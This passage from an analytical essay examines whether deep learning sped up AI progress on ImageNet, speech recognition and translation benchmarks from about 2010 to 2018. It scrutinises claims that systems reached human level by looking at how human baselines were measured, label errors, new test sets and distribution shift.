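| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.7 | 0.16 |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 2004–2011 | 15.2% to 16.1% | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| 2011–2015 | 16.1% to 8.0% | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 2017–2022 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 0.2 | 0.03 |

On a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional change, speech recognition error rates fell about three times as fast from 2011 to 2015 as from 2000 to 2004. But they had fallen almost as fast in the late 1990s, when systems used Gaussian mixture models. In percentage points, they fell more than twice as fast in the late 1990s as in the first years of deep learning.

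The choice of starting year also matters. Microsoft's 2011 network did not beat IBM's error rate from 2004, partly because it was trained on much less speech. From IBM's 15.2 percent in 2004 to its 8.0 percent in 2015, the logarithm of the error rate fell by 0.06 a year, the same as from 2000 to 2004. By this measure, deep learning made up for a standstill and returned speech recognition to its old trend. That may be too harsh on deep learning, since the two IBM systems were tested on different recordings and nobody ran public telephone tests for much of the time between them. Still, the scores give much stronger support for the claim that progress was faster than in the years just before than for the claim that it was faster than ever.

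### Scores near zero

Benchmarks contain some wrong answers in their own keys. If the key is wrong for a share q of the items, then for small errors, roughly,

measured error = true error + q

The ImageNet organisers found five wrong labels in 1,500 pictures, so q is about 0.3 percent. If a system halved its true error from 6.4 to 3.2 percent, its measured error would fall from 6.7 to 3.5 percent. The logarithm would fall by 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is a small distortion. But if a system halved its true error from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, its measured error would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 percent, and the logarithm would fall by only 0.34, about half the true amount. Wrong labels therefore hardly affect the ImageNet series up to 2015, but they could make a later series look flat while systems were still improving.

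Other problems make scores look too good. The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 21 words, and researchers can gain that much by tuning a system to the test. The team that reached 4.3 percent acknowledged that it had optimised its settings on the test set and that most test speakers also appear in the training recordings. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM researchers reported that this was true of 36 of the 40 speakers, and noted that their acoustic models were very good at memorising speech patterns from training.

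The CallHome calls are between friends and relatives, while nearly all the training calls are between strangers. From 2015 to 2017, IBM's error rate fell by 31 percent on Switchboard (from 8.0 to 5.5 percent) and by 27 percent on CallHome (from 14.1 to 10.3 percent). Because the two drops were proportionally similar, voices familiar from the training data can't explain most of the improvement in those years.

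### A jump or a faster rate

A single jump in progress affects forecasts very differently from a lasting rise in its rate. If an ability is 40 years away at the old rate, a jump worth five years of progress leaves 35 years to go, while a lasting doubling of the rate leaves 20.

The winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest cut the error rate by about as much as five years of progress at the 2010 to 2011 rate would have. If this had been only a one-time jump, the error rate would have gone back to falling by about 9 percent a year, and the 2015 winner would have had an error rate of about 12.6 percent. The actual figure was 3.57 percent, so progress had also sped up, at least for a few years. But the earlier rate comes from a single interval, between 2010 and 2011, in which the organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories. Nobody knows what the older methods would have achieved with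 another five years of contests.

A period of fast progress like this is to be expected after a new method arrives, because the method has many faults that are easy to fix and many more people start fixing them. The ImageNet challenge drew six teams in 2012 and 36 in 2014, though some of the newcomers entered only the detection contest, which began in 2013. Whether AI as a whole speeds up for good depends on how often such methods appear, and two benchmarks over a few years can't show that.

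### Constantin's review of ten tasks

In a January 2017 review, Constantin asked how much deep learning had changed the trend in each field. She collected the charts and scores she could find and looked for breaks in them.

| Task | What she found | A jump from deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | Dramatic gain in 2012 | Yes |
| Transcribing speech | Gains levelling off, then a break in 2011 | Yes |
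| Reading handwritten digits | Error of 0.7–0.8% in 1998, 0.4% within five years, 0.21% within twenty | Large gains, now levelling off |
| Chess | Nearly straight line in ratings, with a jump in 2008 from better hardware | No |
| Go | AlphaGo far ahead of earlier programs, but with far more hardware and data | No clear one |
| Atari games | Scores above human level in many games | No older systems to compare |
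| Translation | No clear trend | Unclear |
| Answering questions | Steady gains, with a break around 2006 | No |
| Analogies from the SAT | Steady gains, none from deep learning | No |
| Recognising paraphrases | Steady gains, best result from an older method | No |

She concluded that deep learning had brought sudden jumps in images and speech, but not in strategy games or language. She wondered whether the gains in images and speech were larger than the extra computing power would explain. In games, she thought "you get out what you put in". Multiplying the hardware by a given factor added roughly the same number of rating points each time, so ratings rose steadily while computing power grew exponentially.

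Some of her "no" answers rest on little evidence. The only deep-learning chess program she had was Giraffe, which Matthew Lai of Imperial College London wrote in 2015. It played about as well as the programs of the late 1990s, but it was a single new program compared with an approach that had been tuned for decades, and she acknowledged that later deep-learning programs might do better. In question answering, neural networks had been in use only since 2014, so her chart covered at most three years of their results.

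Her answer for language was fair at the time but soon went out of date. Hernandez and Brown note that systems took 15 years to match people's scores on handwritten digits and seven years on ImageNet, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests released in 2018. These times are an imperfect measure of acceleration because they also depend on how hard each test was and how good systems already were when it appeared.

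Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down. She later added a correction at the top of her post, saying that this was wrong because gains in accuracy must shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. She wrote that the negative logarithm of the ImageNet error had risen roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012. The yearly figures above fit this description, except that the line became somewhat steeper in 2014 and 2015.

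She did not correct her claim that BLEU scores showed no improvement in translation. Her figures covered three language pairs in 2008 and five in 2012, and only two pairs appear in both years:

| Into English from | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | – |
| Farsi | – | 0.27 |
| Dari | – | 0.24 |
| Korean | – | 0.11 |

The average fell from 0.37 to 0.27, mostly because the set of languages changed. Scores for the two language pairs measured in both years moved in opposite directions, and the texts may have differed in difficulty. Even a sound comparison of 2008 with 2012 would not measure deep learning's effect, because no neural network translated whole sentences competitively until 2014.

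### More computation or better methods

If AI progress did speed up, the cause matters, because a speed-up that comes from spending more can last only as long as spending keeps growing.

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the number of arithmetic operations used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. That is about 18 doublings, or one every three to four months. Earlier growth had roughly followed Moore's law, the rule that chips double in capacity about every two years. At that rate, it would have grown eightfold in six years. The rest, a factor of nearly 40,000, must have come from paying for more processors and learning to use many of them at once.

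Hernandez then looked at the other side with Tom Brown. Instead of asking how accurate the best system was, they fixed the accuracy at 79.1 percent (top-5), the level of their copy of the 2012 winner, and asked how much computation later networks needed to reach it. They trained public versions of these networks, stopped each one when it reached the target, and calculated

computation = operations per picture × pictures per pass × number of passes

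By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 winner, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and used half as many operations per pass. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times better.

The factor of 44 is less exact than it looks. The 2012 network had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. A small change in how the step size shrinks during training also made many later networks two to four times more efficient by this measure. But the method leaves out the 2012 network's own advance, because no earlier system could reach its accuracy with a practical amount of computing. Hernandez and Brown therefore think they underestimated progress.

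By the same measure, translation improved faster than vision, though it had looked like the slowest of the three fields when measured in BLEU. The Transformer, a network design from 2017, matched Google's 2014 translation network with 61 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved every six months. But the 2014 network was a first attempt, and first attempts usually waste a lot of computation.

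Hernandez and Brown speculatively estimated that the "effective" computation used in the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the growth in computation by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They thought their efficiency results justified a modest shift towards expecting faster progress in the short term, and possibly a large one in the long term if the trend continued.

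### Dividing the credit in vision

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to divide the gains on ImageNet between algorithms, computation and data. They collected published results for image networks, with the year, the computation and the number of training pictures for each, and fitted the model

accuracy = s(C) × s(D), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

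D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures)

Accuracy here is the share of pictures for which a network's first guess is right. Computation and the number of pictures are measured as multiples of what the 2012 winner used, so for that network both logarithms are zero and the model gives an accuracy of 61 percent. With the 2015 algorithms and the same computation and pictures, the model gives 69 percent. With the 2012 algorithms and ten times the computation, it gives 66 percent.

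Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much algorithms, computation and data each contributed to the gain in accuracy from one network to another. They changed the year (which stands for algorithms), the computation and the data one at a time from the old values to the new. How much each change adds depends on the order, so they averaged over all six possible orders. From the 2012 winner to a 50-layer residual network of 2015, algorithms account for 65 percent of the gain and computation for 35 percent. Data adds nothing because both networks learned from the same pictures. From the 2012 winner to ViT-e, a much larger later network, the shares are 42 percent for algorithms, 44 percent for computation and 15 percent for data. Better algorithms therefore produced most of the gain in the years that impressed people, and computation became more important later. The shares hardly change when Erdil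 and Besiroglu measure accuracy in log-odds, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)).

The pace of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, but their 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months. The halving time in their model also depends on the target accuracy, falling from 7.7 months at 60 percent to less than one month at 88 percent, because older designs would need impractical amounts of computation to reach the higher target.

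Algorithms and computation are also hard to separate. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989 and cut its errors by more than half by adding modern techniques, without any extra data or computation. But a miniature version of a modern Transformer did badly with the same small amount of computation. Some new designs are better only because computers have become fast enough for them, and a model like Erdil and Besiroglu's has to attribute the gain to either algorithms or computation.

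The model also cannot show whether algorithms began to improve faster, because it assumes that they improved at a constant pace. Erdil and Besiroglu say that their data are too poor to test this. The rise in computation is the only clear acceleration in these studies, and adding computation is an inefficient way to make progress. In their model, when the error rate is already low, halving the portion that more computation can remove takes about 90 times as much computation.

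### What researchers noticed

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In May and June 2016 they invited 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied. They offered payment for the survey, which took about 12 minutes and gave each person a random selection of the questions. They left the topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views would not be more likely to answer. Respondents and non-respondents differed little in seniority, citations, gender or country of origin.

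Sixty-seven percent of respondents said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career, and 10 percent said the first half. But the median career was only six years long, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2013 to 2016 with 2010 to 2013, and could not say from experience whether either period was faster than the 1990s. People may also notice more of a field's progress as they learn more about it. Everyone in the sample worked in machine learning, where deep learning had its successes, while Hanson's veterans came mostly from other parts of AI and before 2015 had rarely noticed any speed-up.

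Believing in a speed-up did not make researchers expect human-level AI soon. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up survey from 2019. The same analysis put the date for a 50 percent chance at 2058 for the 2016 answers and 2060 for the 2019 answers, although the 2019 question set an easier standard, which was doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Among the 49 people who answered both times, with the definition unchanged, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in so small a group the shift could be due to chance.

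## Whether the systems had reached human level

Daniel Dewey compiled evidence for Open Philanthropy that included two comparisons with people. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky wrote that the best ImageNet error rate of 2015 was 3.6 percent, lower than "a trained human's error of 5.1%", and that Baidu's Deep Speech 2 "outperformed trained humans" on three of four transcription tasks. Within two years, Microsoft had also claimed to match people at transcribing phone calls and translating news.

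The claim that a system has reached human level is stronger than the claim that its error rate has fallen. A program that makes half as many mistakes as last year's may still be poor, but one that matches people seems to have solved the task. How much the claim means depends on which people took the test, how hard they tried, and whether the result holds for new pictures, recordings and texts.

### The person behind the 5.1 percent

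The ImageNet organisers measured human error to put GoogLeNet's winning result of 2014 in perspective. They built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked a person to pick five. Without practice this is extremely hard, mainly because people don't realise that the right category is on the list. The organisers therefore relied on two people who had practised:

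| | Practice pictures | Test pictures | Person's top-5 error | GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The widely cited human error rate of 5.1 percent is the first annotator's score. If the organisers had published only the second annotator's, people could have said that Clarifai's network, with an error of 11.7 percent, reached human level in 2013. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category, so more practice would probably have helped. On the 204 pictures that both annotators labelled, at least one was right about all but 2.4 percent, a lower error than either had alone, while GoogLeNet's error was 4.9 percent.

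The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. Of the 1,500 pictures, both misclassified only 30, the annotator alone misclassified 46, and the network alone misclassified 72. Fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, caused 37 percent of the annotator's mistakes but only 7 percent of the network's. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects, photographs altered with a colour filter, and drawings, statues and toys. The annotator never missed an object because it was small. The comparison therefore depended partly on the organisers' decision in 2012 to include 120 breeds of dog, and a test with more small objects and fewer dog breeds would have favoured people.

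In February 2015, the four Microsoft researchers who later built the residual networks claimed the first published result better than the human score. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports an error of 4.94 percent for six networks combined. The margin of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three pictures out of 1,500. With a sample that small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the annotator's error is roughly 4.0 to 6.2 percent, so the result is best described as a tie. Microsoft's error of 3.57 percent in December was below that whole range, so by the end of 2015 networks had beaten this annotator at this task.

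The Microsoft researchers wrote that their result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors with everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their system made no mistakes in 113 categories, but it missed 49 percent of the letter openers and 38 percent of the spotlights.

### Pictures that fool a network

Researchers already had stronger evidence that networks and people recognise objects differently. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that they could make a network misclassify almost any picture with changes too small for people to see. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. The team were hardly hostile to deep learning, since they included Sutskever, and Szegedy later built GoogLeNet with colleagues at Google.

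They started with a picture x that the network classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change r that would make it choose some wrong label l:

minimise the size of r, so that the network's label for x + r is l

Every pixel also had to stay within the normal range of brightness, from 0 to 1. Finding the very smallest change is too hard, so they looked for an r that minimised

c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

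and searched for a value of c at which the network just gave the wrong label. This is training in reverse: the weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the picture to reduce the loss for a wrong label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for small changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. The search succeeded for every picture tried. The 2012 ImageNet network labeled a whole series of the altered photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

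Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The altered digits also caused errors in networks that had not been used to make them. When digits were altered to defeat one small network, another with a different number of units misread 20 percent of them, while slightly stronger random noise caused no errors.

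Adversarial examples don't make the ImageNet scores wrong, because such pictures don't turn up by chance in a photo collection. But they matter when someone has a reason to deceive the system, and they show that a network can match a person's score while relying on features of a picture that the person doesn't notice.

### A new test set built by the old recipe

A simpler worry was that networks had become good at ImageNet's particular test pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by making a new test set in the same way as the original. They took pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and gave workers on Mechanical Turk the original instructions. They ran more than 60 published systems on 10,000 new pictures. The figures below show how often the systems' first guesses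 were right.

| Network | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2012 contest | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| 152-layer residual network, 2015 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Best on the original pictures, 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

With five guesses per image, the best network's accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent. Recht and colleagues compare this loss to about five years of progress in the contest. The loss also exceeds the human error rate of 5.1 percent.

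They considered three explanations. Bad luck in the choice of pictures could move a score by only about 1 point in a sample of 10,000. Repeated tuning to the old test pictures, as in the Baidu case, was more plausible. But later networks came from researchers who had had more years to tune against those pictures, so they should have lost the most accuracy. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lie close to a straight line:

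new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

The remaining explanation was that the new pictures were a little harder. When the team built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the networks scored almost exactly as well as they had originally. So accuracy could change by more than 10 points depending on how strictly people had sorted the pictures, even under the same written procedure.

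This experiment weakens claims that the systems had reached human level but supports claims that they had improved. From the 2012 winner to the residual network of 2015, accuracy rose by 21.8 points on the old pictures and 23.0 points on the new ones. The relative drop in errors was larger on the old pictures. The error rate fell by half on those (from 43.5 to 21.7 percent) and by 41 percent on the new ones (from 56.0 to 33.0 percent). By either measure, most of the improvement carried over to pictures that nobody could have tuned a system for.

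### Chairs lying on their backs

The new pictures still came from the same website as the old ones, and people who post photographs tend to show objects the right way up and in their usual places. A network can exploit this, for example by using a kitchen background as a clue that an object is a teapot. In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to remove such clues in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph objects at home, with random instructions for the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle. A picture might show a chair lying on its back. The collection has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

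On the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, networks trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45 percent worse than on ImageNet itself. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets later. The drop is striking because ObjectNet's pictures were easier in one respect, since most objects were in the centre with nothing in front of them. Newer networks did better than older ones on ObjectNet as well, but the gap between scores on the two tests stayed large.

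*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that the researcher Ali Borji pointed out that some of ObjectNet's labels are doubtful, but still found a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for this. ObjectNet was probably a better guide than the ImageNet score to how accurate a network of that period would be on a robot in people's homes.

### When the network is right and the label is wrong

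Some of the networks' apparent mistakes were faults in the test. The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures only confirmed or rejected a proposed label, usually without knowing what the other categories were. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that more than a fifth of the pictures contain objects from several categories, and that the official label is often not what people consider the main object. One picture labeled "picket fence" shows a groom and a gown in front of the fence, and a network whose first guess is "gown" gets no credit.

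Outright labelling errors may also be more common than the 0.3 percent that the ImageNet organisers found. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, cite a later estimate of 5.8 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from stricter standards for what counts as an error, but a labelling error rate that high would make comparisons between very accurate systems much less meaningful.

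Relabelling ImageNet's pictures made networks look better in one study, but in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer et al. (2020) collected new labels more carefully and found that the latest networks had improved substantially less than their official scores suggested. Some of the late improvement must therefore have come from learning patterns specific to ImageNet's labelling process. Most of these networks were newer than those cited in the 2014 to 2016 argument for urgency.

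Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one very large network made on 20,000 pictures. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 of these were correct, unclear or the fault of the label. For example, the network had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". It had also called a yellow car a taxi, which the reviewers could confirm only by recognising a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. The corrections cut the error rate from 3.7 to 2.1 percent. But about 40 percent of the remaining 378 mistakes would be obvious to a person, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

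Pictures that contain several objects may also explain part of the drop that Recht's team found. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that such pictures are more common in the new test set, so a scoring rule that accepts only one label penalises networks more there. The best way to measure this effect is to accept every correct label and test people on the same pictures.

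### Five people and 72 networks

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, did this in a project that took over a year. Three of the researchers first marked as right or wrong every answer that 72 networks had given for about 40,000 original and new pictures. Five of the researchers then practised on other pictures, wrote a guide to the categories and consulted a judge of dog shows. Finally, each of the five labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new pictures in random order. They gave one answer per picture, which counted as correct if it named any object in the picture.

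| | Original pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50-layer residual network, a 2015 design | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best network tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% |

No person's accuracy differed by more than 1 point between the original and new pictures, while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points. So pictures with several correct labels explain only part of the drop that Recht's team found. If the new pictures were harder for everyone, people should have done worse on them too. Training on a billion Instagram pictures did not close the gap for the best network.

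By 2020 the best network beat two of the five people on the original pictures, so "human level" was a fair description of its score there. Shankar and colleagues estimate that the same five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, so the description was too generous then. The older comparison used top-5 error, which allows five guesses and so can make fine distinctions unnecessary. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so a system that recognises a turtle can name all five and always be right. The typical network's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points lower when it had one guess, with any correct label accepted, than when it had five.

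The result also depends on the category of picture. With animals left out, the five people correctly labeled about 97 to 99 percent of the original pictures, and the best network about 95 percent. On the new pictures, the network fell to 89 percent, while the people stayed at about 97 percent or above. There were only ten pictures that all five people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. There were 27 that all 72 networks got wrong, most of them showing objects such as a cup or a nail.

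The people tested, however, had all co-written the study, and they spent a median of 36 hours on the final test, with the guide and 100 example pictures per category to consult. An untrained person would have done far worse. Three of them had seen the test pictures while reviewing the networks' answers, but they waited six months before taking the test, and the two who had not seen the pictures also beat the best network. The study measures what people can do with training, which is a reasonable comparison for a network trained on over a million labelled pictures.

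Researchers now also test models that take both pictures and questions as input. BLINK, a benchmark from 2024, consists of questions that people can answer at a glance, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People got about 96 percent right and GPT-4V, the best model at the time, about 51 percent. Later models have scored higher, but the original results show that nine years after networks beat the ImageNet annotator, a leading model could still fail at visual tasks that people find easy.

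### Deep Speech 2 and the "trained humans"

The first claim in Dewey's list, about speech recognition, concerned recordings of people reading aloud from the Wall Street Journal and from books, which are much easier to transcribe than conversation. Baidu compared its system with Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid small amounts to transcribe short clips. Calling them "trained humans" made the result sound more impressive than it was, since nobody had trained them as transcribers. Baidu's paper also included recordings with foreign accents and background noise, and the workers made fewer mistakes than the system on most of these.

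### What counts as human error on the telephone

Microsoft's claim of 2016 and 2017 was more ambitious because it concerned telephone conversations. For decades, researchers had quoted a human error rate of about 4 percent on Switchboard. *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2017) traced that figure to a paper that cited only a "personal communication" for it.

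To measure human performance on NIST's 2000 telephone test, Microsoft's researchers added the test recordings to one of the batches Microsoft already sent to a transcription company every week. They didn't tell the company. One transcriber typed each segment, and another listened again and corrected it. IBM's researchers asked for much more effort when they measured human performance on the same test. Their transcribers knew about the experiment, studied the transcription rules and could listen to one speaker's whole side of a conversation. Several worked independently, and the researchers used the best one's transcript after a further check. Altogether, people listened to the recordings between 12 and 18 times.

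| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| People, Microsoft's measurement | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| People, IBM's measurement | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system of 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both systems made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers but more than IBM's. On Switchboard, Microsoft's system made only about 21 fewer word errors than the company's transcribers. Later in 2017 another Microsoft system reached a 5.1 percent error rate on Switchboard, matching IBM's human figure. On CallHome, careful listeners still made far fewer errors than both systems in the table.

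Even these human figures measure how often one person's transcript disagrees with another's, which the researchers treat as correct, so they are not strictly error rates. Xiong and colleagues mention an earlier study of a different set of calls, in which transcripts disagreed by 4.1 to 4.5 percent when made extremely carefully and by 9.6 percent when made quickly. The human level on phone calls can therefore more than double depending on how carefully people transcribe them.

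Microsoft's figure suits a company that wants to know whether software can replace its usual transcription service, but it is too high as a measure of how well people can understand speech. The comparison also gave the system an advantage, because the transcribers handled each short segment separately, while the system used a numerical summary of each speaker's voice taken from that speaker's whole side of the conversation.

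The system's transcripts resembled the human ones in more than their error rates. The system and the transcribers had trouble with the same speakers and made similar frequent errors, and people shown transcripts with mistakes found it very hard to tell which ones a person had written. On ImageNet, by contrast, the first annotator and GoogLeNet mostly failed on different pictures.

### Speakers the systems had heard less of

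Microsoft's researchers limited their conclusion to cases with "sufficient matched training data", and this condition proved important. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a test of speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the services got about 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

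Both rates are several times higher than the 5 or 6 percent that Microsoft and IBM had reported on Switchboard three years earlier. The commercial services were different systems from the research ones, and field interviews are harder to transcribe than telephone calls between strangers on a set topic. The study also didn't test human transcribers under the same conditions, so it can't show how far the services were from human level. But it does show that an average can hide a very large difference between groups of speakers. Companies update their services often, so the figures aren't a reliable measure of the gap today.

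### Translating news from Chinese

In March 2018, Microsoft claimed that its best system had reached parity with professional translators in translating Chinese news into English. Its researchers had bilingual raters score translations of news from the 2017 WMT contest, and defined parity as finding no statistically significant difference between the system's scores and the translators'. This is a weak standard, because a test that is too small or too noisy can miss a real difference, which would then be counted as parity.

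The raters also judged each sentence separately. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to work out from the rest of the article whether to write "he", "she" or "they". A rater who sees only one sentence can't tell whether the pronoun is right, or whether the system translated the same name differently earlier.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare Microsoft's machine translations with human ones, either one sentence at a time or as whole articles. For accuracy, the translators had no significant preference when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. For fluency, they preferred the human version in both cases.

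Antonio Toral and three colleagues also found that half of the test's "Chinese" articles were English articles that people had translated into Chinese for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is easier to translate back. On the articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. As judges, professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing human work from the machine's.

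These checks showed that the system had not reached parity with human translators, though it was still very good. In September 2014, neural networks had only just beaten a standard phrase-based translation program. Less than four years later, critics needed professional judges and whole articles to show convincingly that people were still better at translating news.

WMT's organisers have changed their contest in the directions the critics wanted. In 2025 they chose texts for their difficulty, supplied whole documents and used professional annotators. By then the contest included large language models as well as specialised translation systems. The organisers' report on the 2024 contest is subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

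### What the comparisons with people added

For judging the pace of AI in 2016, it mattered little whether a network's error rate was just above or just below the human rate of 5.1 percent. Nothing special happens inside a network when its score passes a person's, and the date when it does depends on how long the person practised and how many dog breeds they had to tell apart.

If software scored close to a paid transcriber on ordinary telephone calls, that was good evidence that it could do much of the transcriber's work, as long as the calls resembled those in its training data. Benchmark scores were poor evidence of how well systems would handle other accents, unusual camera angles or whole documents, so users had to test those separately. People need such tests less, because a person who can recognise a chair upright can nearly always recognise it on its back.

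The claim that AI had improved quickly is better supported than the claim that it had caught up with people, and the argument from fast progress to urgency depends only on the first. But Karnofsky's published list presented the two claims together, and a reader who took "beating a trained human" to mean that machines could now see would have overestimated how much of the problem of vision the new methods had solved.

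## Whether better test scores show more general ability

The pace-of-progress argument needs the scores of 2010 to 2015 to be evidence about general ability, meaning competence that carries over to tasks that nobody built or tuned the system for. People who say that AI is becoming more general may mean any of three things:

- One method works in many fields.
- One system does many tasks.
- Gains on one test predict gains on other tests.

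By 2015 the first claim was clearly true of deep learning, and the second was mostly false because each network still did one job. The third was hard even to test across fields, because a speech recogniser can't be tested on identifying dog breeds in photographs.

The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, Miles Brundage distinguished between the first two claims in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He wrote that AI had mostly moved towards "general approaches for building narrow systems", which need not bring general systems much closer. Deep reinforcement learning had worked on Atari games, robots and dialogue with little hand-tuning, but researchers got a separate system each time. AlphaGo itself took a team of 15 to 20 people, some hand-made features for Go, and up to 280 graphics processors. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind, the Google company that built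 AlphaGo, had got the same result by running its Atari program on Go. He thought general systems would need transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do another, and he saw no breakthrough in that area comparable to AlphaGo.

### First steps

In a 2012 article, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described the "first-step fallacy", in which people see an early success, assume that the remaining steps are more of the same, and count the success as progress towards the final goal. Someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. Marcus made the same point with his remark about the ladder and the moon.

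Dreyfus was right that an early success guarantees nothing, but it can still be evidence of further progress. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the method keeps working as people extend it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that some methods do. He wrote that over 70 years researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a task into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back. Search and learning, which improve with more computation, had overtaken those programs in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

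Sutton's history is a good reason to expect learning methods to keep improving as computers do. But his examples are programs that play one game or do one job, so they are much weaker evidence about when anyone might build a general system.

### From a translation network to general-purpose models

The strongest reply to that critic came out of machine translation, the field whose scores had improved least by 2015. Kearns (2026) describes the history in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis. In 2017, Google researchers designed the Transformer for translation, keeping the Montreal group's attention mechanism but dropping the recurrent networks around it. A recurrent network must read a sentence one word at a time, while a Transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, which made it practical to train much larger networks.

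Researchers then trained Transformers on a different task, predicting the next word in ordinary internet text. This one task requires several abilities, such as some French to complete "the French for cheese is" and arithmetic to complete "seventeen plus eight is". In 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues proposed rewriting many language tasks as questions and answers, so that one model could attempt them all. A year later Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models trained on more internet text seemed to get better at all of them. Other researchers found that prediction improved smoothly as they increased network size, text and computation together. The computation used to train language models grew tenfold about every five years before 2017, and tenfold every 1.2 years afterwards.

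So a general approach for building narrow systems became one for building fairly general systems within a few years of Brundage's essay. Opinion took longer to change. In 2021 AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, still described machine learning methods as "far from producing fully general AI systems", though it reported important progress towards more general ones.

This history helps the people who argued from deep learning to urgency, but it doesn't show that they interpreted the test scores correctly. Kearns notes that nobody foresaw general-purpose models when the Transformer appeared, and the scores didn't indicate them either. The Transformer, the most general method to come from the three fields, was developed for translation, which had gained the least of the three up to 2015.

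### Frostbite and the Frisbee
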